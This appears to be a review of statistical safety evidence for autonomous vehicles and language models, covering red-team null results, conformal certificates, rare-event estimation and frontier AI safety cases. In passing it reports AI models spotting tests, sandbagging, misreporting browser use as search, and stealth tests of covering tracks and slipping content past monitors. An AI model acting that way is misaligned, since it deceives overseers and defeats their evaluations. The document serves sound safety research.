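Engineers also use operating data to decide whether to expand. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires developers to keep updating the safety case from experience. Its main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the braking car, one indicator could be the share of encounters in which the margin fails. If that share exceeds 0.001, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Crash counts are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened, while near misses and similar warnings are leading indicators.

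Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow when a little safe operation is used to justify somewhat more, which then justifies more. They call this practice confidence bootstrapping. Their method starts from a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults and makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else. It uses this prior and the amount of operation without a mishap to calculate a confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation for which a mishap is still unlikely enough. The table shows the prior confidence needed for a 95 per cent probability of no mishap.

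| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed | Horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 times the time so far |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 times |
| 3 | 90% | Equal to the time so far |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 times |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 times |

The horizons in the last column are shorter because a growing fleet uses them up faster. In one example, five autonomous trucks on a closed site such as a mine run for two years without a mishap, and prior confidence is 92 per cent. Those five trucks could run for another ten years. If the operator adds ten trucks a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

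In the last row, the prior confidence is already about as high as the confidence the operator wants, so the trial adds almost nothing. Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence because it proves that the system has a fault. That response is reasonable early on, but even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident. If its accident rate is one in 100 million kilometres, it has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in the first 10 million.

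Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied operational logs that record a failure but not whether the software missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

For example, suppose a good monitor misses one danger in 10,000 decisions and raises one false alarm in a million, while a bad monitor makes each error once in 10,000 decisions. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the monitor is good sees one unlabelled failure in a short log. Counting it as a missed danger seems cautious, but it leaves the assessor's confidence at about 90 per cent because both monitors miss dangers equally often. If the failure was a false alarm, confidence should have dropped to about 8 per cent.

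Even with better logs, analysts cannot observe what would have happened if the monitor had not made the car brake, so they have to reconstruct it in simulation.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The intervals in the table were calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates, treating the human rate as known.

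| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Human crash rates are harder to establish than the intervals suggest. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, gives Waymo's results some support. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.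 The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco. IIHS also warned that the national data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because no other company publishes its mileage.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if none of the three most serious crashes had been fatal, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the American average of 1.09. A single death would raise the bound to 1.75. The national average is also only a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads.

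Waymo updates these figures regularly, so optional stopping applies to them too. It makes no practical difference for serious injuries, because an e-process that tests the human rate against a tenth of that rate would have passed 10¹⁹, far above the 20 needed. For deaths, the same test would have reached only about 14, even with no deaths.

### When an update changes the system

All these methods are much harder to apply when the software changes. Waymo combines all its software releases in one comparison, because splitting the data would leave too little for each. The result is an average over all miles driven so far, and recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown. At Waymo's (2026) rate of more than 4 million miles a week, a release that lasted three months would cover about 52 million miles. Human drivers would have about 11 crashes with serious injuries over that distance,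 so a bad release would probably show up in the injury figures. But even if there were no deaths, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be 5.8 per 100 million miles, five times the national average.

Combining data from several versions also weakens the conclusion an e-process can support. If the braking car's engineers carry their evidence across updates, they test the hypothesis that every version has a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 encounters. Rejecting it shows only that at least one version had a lower rate, and they may have already replaced that version. To make a claim about the new version alone, they have to restart the e-process at 1.

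Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a fatal crash in testing would probably force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. They suggest that a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. But new software makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may handle less well.

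Researchers have proposed carrying evidence over when there is good reason to believe the update made nothing worse. Bishop and colleagues note that the old record then, if anything, overestimates the new version's failure rate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, developed the mathematics for this kind of argument. However, even a small doubt about the improvement can weaken the argument considerably. If the engineers are 95 per cent sure the update is no worse, and it could otherwise fail once in 100 encounters, the doubt adds 0.0005 to the failure rate, which is half of what the target allows.

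The claim that an update improves the system also needs evidence. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without a clear trend. Fixing faults may also bring little benefit if each would have caused a failure only once in thousands of years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that tests built from deliberately risky scenarios could find mainly faults of this kind, whereas ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults likely to matter in use.

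The braking car's engineers have an easier task than Waymo because their network only estimates distances. They can run the new version on the stored calibration images and calculate a new margin, if nobody used those images to train it or to choose between versions. They can also run both versions side by side in cars on the road. The new network can exceed a 3.5-metre margin only if the old one exceeded 3.4 metres or the new estimate is more than 0.1 metres longer than the old one. If the new estimate is never more than 0.1 metres longer in 30,000 encounters, the new network fails in at most 0.001 + 0.0001 of encounters, with 90 per cent confidence overall. This comparison does not require measuring true distances, but it works only for small updates, since a thoroughly retrained network would differ from the old one far more often.

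Neither shortcut works for a complete driving system, because a new version that brakes earlier or chooses another lane creates situations that the old recordings do not contain.

### Learning from accidents

Some safety engineers object to gathering evidence on public roads. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Philip Koopman argues that bootstrapping from mishap-free testing exposes road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is probably perfect and to releasing updates in phases. A run without accidents is weak evidence that it was acceptable to start the run, and the people who bear the risk include pedestrians who never agreed to it. The risk also accumulates across fleets. If 14 independent fleets each have a 5 per cent chance of a mishap in one stage, the chance of at least one mishap is about 51 per cent.

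According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues argue that bootstrapping is inevitable because claims of very high safety always have some chance of being wrong. Starting small at least limits the harm if they are. This is a good argument for expanding slowly, but it does not justify the first stage, which depends almost entirely on the prior confidence. Waymo similarly says that its safety case must establish before each release that the system is safe enough, and that crash data confirm the safety case afterwards.

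Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on the test miles. For the braking car, engineers could monitor how often the margin fails and expand the fleet only while the claim about that rate and the safety case's other claims hold. On the quiet route described earlier, if misses are no more common in critical encounters than in others, the margin fails about 1,000 times for every collision that its failures cause. The engineers could therefore discover a false assumption long before it affected the crash figures, if enough cars carry a sensor that can detect the failures.

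## What clean tests and conformal certificates show about language models

Before releasing a language model, developers test it with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. If the model gives no harmful answer to a fixed list of these prompts, the developer has a null result, the same kind of evidence as a run of encounters in which the braking car's margin never failed. But language models operate on a much larger scale. A model that receives a billion prompts a day and answers one in a million harmfully will give a thousand harmful answers a day.

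### How far a clean test can shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a null result is worth by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate p. Under the second, the rate is half that, because safety reports often claim a 50 per cent improvement. If the n prompts are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio

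((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ,

and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by this number. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. An assessor who started with even odds would end up only 56 per cent sure of the lower rate.

Kaur's evidential ceiling is the largest shift in the odds that any one result can produce within a testing budget. A benchmark's strongest evidence of safety is a clean test, so the ceiling is the ratio above with n set to the most prompts the budget allows. When the rate p is low, the ratio is roughly e^(−np/2), so cutting the odds by a factor of k takes about 2 ln(k) / p prompts.

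| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | Factor from 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 13.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 1.30 |
| 0.0001 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 1.03 |
| 0.00001 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 1.003 |

With 100,000 prompts, a clean test can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 0.000014. Kaur presents this as an impossibility result, but a million prompts would lower the threshold tenfold. The threshold also depends on the comparison, since half as many prompts would be enough if the safer model almost never gave a harmful answer.

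How strong the evidence an assessor should demand is depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, needs evidence that cuts those odds by a factor of 100 before approving release.

Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds one harmful answer. With 520 prompts, the harmful answer is stronger evidence when the elevated rate is below about 0.0013, and the clean test is stronger evidence above that. Above about 0.0027, one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, because more would be expected at the elevated rate. The harmful answer still proves that the model can produce such output, which no number of clean answers can rule out.

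### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published test suites, using only the number of prompts in each. Seven of the suites have at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean test to support a harm rate below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.001. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 has a 59 per cent chance of a clean test on AdvBench and a 73 per cent chance on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT.

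Comparing two models takes more data. Detecting a drop from 0.01 to 0.005 with 80 per cent probability requires about 3,679 prompts per model. The suites' chances of detecting it range from 15 per cent for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59 per cent for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts).

These figures describe sample sizes, not the quality of the tests. Kaur assumed the harm rates and acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest uses harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too often. SafetyBench, the largest suite in the audit, is a multiple-choice test, so it does not elicit harmful answers.

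### When the assumptions fail

Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, which makes the answers correlated. If AdvBench had 25 prompts per template, and answers within a template had a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test would rise from 0.57 to about 1.9 per cent.

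Answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. As Kaur points out, a reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that lead to such a response, 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but not for the share of harmful responses.

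Human red-teamers adapt each prompt to the previous answer, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the acceptable model. The same shift would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at an elevated rate of 0.001. If the campaign's chance against the acceptable model is 85 per cent, the factor is only 1.5. Testers therefore need to measure both rates, starting with a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result.

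The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter grader counts more answers as harmful, which can make a category common enough to test. If a grader misses half the harmful answers, the bound from a clean AdvBench run doubles from 0.57 to 1.15 per cent. If the developers change the rule after seeing the answers, the calculation no longer holds.

Finally, the model must treat test prompts like any others. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified records of its own conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one. But if a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 99 per cent of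 the prompts, only about five of AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

Even a valid bound covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark, resemble one another over three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. But these queries are ordinary ones, not attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

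### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI make tests more realistic by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They report that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests.

Across several releases, the rates of misbehaviour predicted from replays were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall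 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Certifying answers by withholding some

Conformal risk control, which keeps an average loss below a target, can be applied to text by letting the software withhold doubtful answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied tasks such as finding names in news text and answering factual questions. Each answer gets a confidence score, and the software releases those that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold by testing candidates on labelled examples in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, as in *Learn then Test*. If future inputs come from the same source as the examples, the average error of released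 answers stays within the target with 90 per cent confidence.

A model that makes too many errors can meet the target only by withholding many answers. Suppose its average error is μ, the target is α and the software withholds a share a of the answers. Even if every withheld answer is completely wrong, the model's total error is at most α(1 − a) + a. This must be at least μ, so

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

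With a 24 per cent error rate and a 10 per cent target, the software must withhold at least 15.6 per cent of answers. The minimum is 78 per cent on a set of search-engine questions where the models averaged an 80 per cent error rate. The software can reach the minimum only if its score separates good answers from bad ones perfectly. If the score is unrelated to the errors, the software must withhold every answer.

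Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets from 5 to 20 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them. Empirical Bernstein, a bound that also uses the observed variance, certified 72, and a betting test like the e-processes used for monitoring certified 80. In 72 of the 80 combinations certified by the betting test, the error varied little from answer to answer. No certified combination exceeded its target in the main test. Hoeffding did better than Bernstein at looser targets. With a 30 per cent target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations and Bernstein certified 35, because Bernstein's bound includes an extra term that can outweigh its advantage when errors vary a lot.

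The certificates usually failed when Kotte calibrated on one data set and tested on another. The error of released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such runs. Adaptive conformal inference did no better, but the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more answers. The adaptive runs are therefore weak evidence against the method.

Kotte also proves a limit for software that is told only whether its released answers were right. If the inputs can change in any way, the software cannot guarantee that the average error of its released answers will always stay below the target unless it releases practically nothing. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the average error is then 100 per cent.

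Kotte's remedy is to check withheld answers too, and a monitor that did so had no violations in the same 16 runs. But the adversary in the proof can also defeat this monitor, because it still checks each released answer only after release. The monitor guarantees only a bound on the average expected error of past answers that scored above a threshold, including withheld ones. This is useful when errors change gradually, because the monitor can detect a problem before it releases anything. Protection against arbitrary change requires checking each answer before release.

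### Removing false claims

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so researchers use conformal methods to filter individual claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software splits the answer into claims, scores each one, often against a reference text, and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration question, the engineers find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. They then use these thresholds as the scores in split conformal prediction. With a 10 per cent target, a new answer retains a false claim at most 10 per cent of the time, averaged over calibration sets.

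An empty answer counts as correct, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or useless answers. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material. Filtering can also leave gaps in the text, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that having a language model repair the gaps can bring false claims back.

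### The same questions, a different setting

Coverage can collapse even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used conformal prediction on difficult multiple-choice questions to produce sets of answers that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. They ran eight small models with their numbers compressed to 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers.

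Calibrating at these settings gave 90.2 per cent coverage. Calibrating at other levels of compression or temperature gave an average of 63.9 per cent and a low of 50.8. On other data sets and models, the same kind of mismatch sometimes had little effect or raised coverage, so engineers cannot apply a standard correction. They can calibrate separately at every setting the service might use and adopt the most cautious threshold, though this makes the answer sets larger. Otherwise, the premise that the model in service is the model tested can become false after a routine change to save memory.

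### Estimating events too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries that came closest to causing harm. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. The method assumes that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Here it falls from 6 to 4, so the next values are about 2.7 and 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.017. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

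The forecast assumes that this trend continues, that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which leaves out other harmful answers.

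Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

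Their results also show that sampling one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Paraphrasing one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues checked their method against direct samples of 10,000 answers, but they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer, so the check cannot confirm estimates as low as 10⁻¹².

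This kind of sampling can also miss failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable or collapse if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's harmful answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that search for triggering inputs, which often find none for the rarest events and return an estimate of zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one and devote more of the budget to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

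*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only a model's answers. If one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes the next, four such stages reach a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the paper estimates how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But it uses artificial prompts generated with the help of another language model, and the estimates vary with the choice of that model. The paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

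### What an author could write in a safety case

The sentences below use example figures. Each needs separate evidence for the premise beside it.

| Result | Sentence it licenses | Premise to support |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers to 520 benchmark prompts | "With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 174 prompts of this kind leads to an answer that our grader marks as harmful." | The prompts are independent, and the model behaves the same outside tests. |
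| One failed red-team campaign | "This result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one." | The campaign's success rates are 10% and 90%. |
| Replayed conversations | "We forecast 10 cases per 100,000 messages. The median error of past forecasts was a factor of 1.5." | Future use and software resemble the replay. |
| A certified release threshold | "With 90% confidence, the average error of released answers is at most 10%." | Future inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples. |
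| A conformal claim filter | "Averaged over calibration sets, at most 10% of filtered answers contain a false claim. Empty answers count as correct." | The questions are exchangeable, and the truth labels are right. |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries | "We forecast a 2% elicitation probability for the riskiest of 90,000 queries. In tests, 72% of such forecasts were within a factor of ten." | The trend continues, and attackers do not adapt. |
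| Sampling from an altered model | "We estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer to this exact query." | The altered model readily produces every important kind of harmful answer that the original can give. |

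## Statistical evidence in published safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has grown quickly since 2024. Most published examples are sketches, in which researchers outline an argument a developer could make but leave out much of the evidence. In the simplest type of argument, called an inability argument, the developer argues that a model could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. For more capable models, developers have to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it.

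Four cases are detailed enough to show where a statistical bound could go. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, provides a template for an inability case about cyberattacks. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards can keep the harm caused by an AI assistant's users low. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a training method could make an AI system that does research honest enough to use.

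| Case | Top claim | What is measured | Sample | Step from the measurement to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | Scores on hacking exercises | None given | A model that scores no higher than an apprentice gives attackers little help. |
| Google DeepMind | The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. | Results on tests of stealth and situational awareness | 5 stealth tests, 11 awareness tests | Severe harm requires both abilities, and the model lacks at least one. |
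| Clymer and colleagues | The assistant adds no more than a threshold T to expected harm. | Time testers need to evade the safeguards | None; the inputs are hypothetical | Longer evasion leaves attackers less time for the attack itself. |
| Buhl and colleagues | The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. | Share of wrong answers, ε | None; ε has no value | The setting can tolerate that share of errors. |

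T and ε are numerical limits, but nobody has measured whether a real system stays below them. None of the four cases uses data to derive an upper bound on the rate of harm, and none uses conformal prediction.

### Hacking scores and the apprentice

Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways for an attacker to use a model, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, a person without expertise uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Testers measure the model's ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The argument ultimately depends on the claim that the model did not score above the apprentice's level.

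The test results can establish that claim directly. The top claim also requires evidence that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the apprentice's score is realistic, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Testers could miss some of that ability because they gave the model poor tools, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Another defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that commercial pressure may lead testers to pick tasks the model does badly.

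They deliberately chose a qualitative risk threshold. In their view, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative threshold for frontier AI, and linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. That is a good reason not to forecast the number of attacks, but an author can still calculate the test score's sampling error. Suppose the apprentice threshold is 40 per cent and the model solves 12 of 40 exercises, or 30 per cent. If the exercises are a random sample of their kind, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's success rate is 44 per cent, so the test has not shown that the model is below the threshold.

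*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an earlier sketch of a safety case that also argues from inability, listing capabilities that a model must not have. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that a case like it would be sufficient.

### Probabilities at the leaves

Every claim in the cyber template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a probability instead. Steve Barrett and colleagues tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using the Assurance 2.0 method. They assessed the branch about new kinds of attack, which testers cannot try in advance. The developer's defence is to watch for such attacks and withdraw the model if necessary.

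The example claim is that the company takes the model offline within seven days of an attack. It has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the company takes the model offline within one more. These sub-claims are the leaves of the argument, meaning that they rest directly on evidence. Each leaf gets a probability, as does each of the four side-claims that justify a step in the reasoning.

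Barrett and colleagues assume illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the leaves. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives a confidence of 0.2 in the seven-day claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 instead gives a negative number, which they round up to zero. For 95 per cent confidence in this claim, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3 per cent, and the full safety case has many more claims.

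Some leaf claims in a safety case require a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues propose the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied least between rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

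The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold:

- Attacks may outpace monitoring: 71 per cent.
- Developers have incentives not to shut a model down: 67 per cent.
- A scheming model could get past fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities: 19 per cent.
- The other five ranged from 62 to 73 per cent.

Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The 67 per cent for the shutdown defeater also seems inconsistent with the 0.8 that Barrett and colleagues assumed for taking the model offline on time.

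Barrett and colleagues use the estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first, starting with those that are likely to hold, easy to check and damaging to the argument. This is a more modest and better use of the estimates than calculating confidence in the whole case. They cite a study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view.

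Measurements could replace some of the forecasts. If a company practised taking its model offline, 427 successful drills in a row would support a success rate of at least 99.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Assessors would still have to ask whether staff would behave the same way in a real emergency, when the shutdown would cost the company money.

Barrett and colleagues also consider including the probability in the claim itself, for example that the chance of cyber harm above a given cost is at most a given percentage. Such a claim is weaker than "no unacceptable risk", but the evidence may support it better. A statistical bound fits most naturally into a claim of this form.

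### Eleven tests that amount to three

In its inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them. Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concludes that the model lacks at least one.

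*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the case. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

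| Ability | Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks. | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behaviour these tests measure. | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks the basic awareness that matters in deployment. | Weak |

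In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the 11 as about three distinct tests. Even under the generous assumption that the tests were drawn independently from all the situations that matter, a model that failed all 11 would have a 95 per cent upper bound of 24 per cent on its success rate. With three tests, the bound would be 63 per cent.

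The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. One requires the model to cover its tracks, and the other requires it to get prohibited content past a monitor. A test of long-term rule-breaking was less useful because a model that plans badly would fail it too. In a test of sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which the reviewers count as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

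More tests of the same kind would not establish that a model lacks awareness, because a model can also fail them by handling tools poorly or by sandbagging. The tests also mostly last a single session, while a deployed model may build up knowledge through memory and repeated use. DeepMind itself had listed sandbagging as a limitation, and had also noted that its human comparison scores were few and noisy.

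The reviewers also dispute that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required concealment, but the examples are imperfect because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change with very large effects.

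It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, which made an outside review possible.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues assume that the model can help with a dangerous project, which rules out an inability argument. A red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. An "uplift model" then estimates how much the delay reduces harm from novices (people with little expertise and less than $30,000). Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year times the average chance of success times the harm from each success.

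Suppose ten novices a year each spend 60 days on an attempt, and a success would kill 1,000 people. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 1 per cent after 20 days of work, 3 per cent after 40 and 5 per cent after 60. That gives 500 expected deaths a year. If safeguards force an attacker to spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work, 60 days yield only 20 days of progress, and expected deaths fall to 100. If the expected toll without any assistant is 50 deaths a year, the safeguarded assistant adds 50, and the developer compares this increase with the threshold T.

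The result depends heavily on how long the red team takes to evade the safeguards. If evasion took half a day for each day of useful work, an attacker would make 40 days of progress, and the assistant would add 250 deaths a year instead of 50. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of which would come from expert judgement. A real safety case would need at least a range for each parameter.

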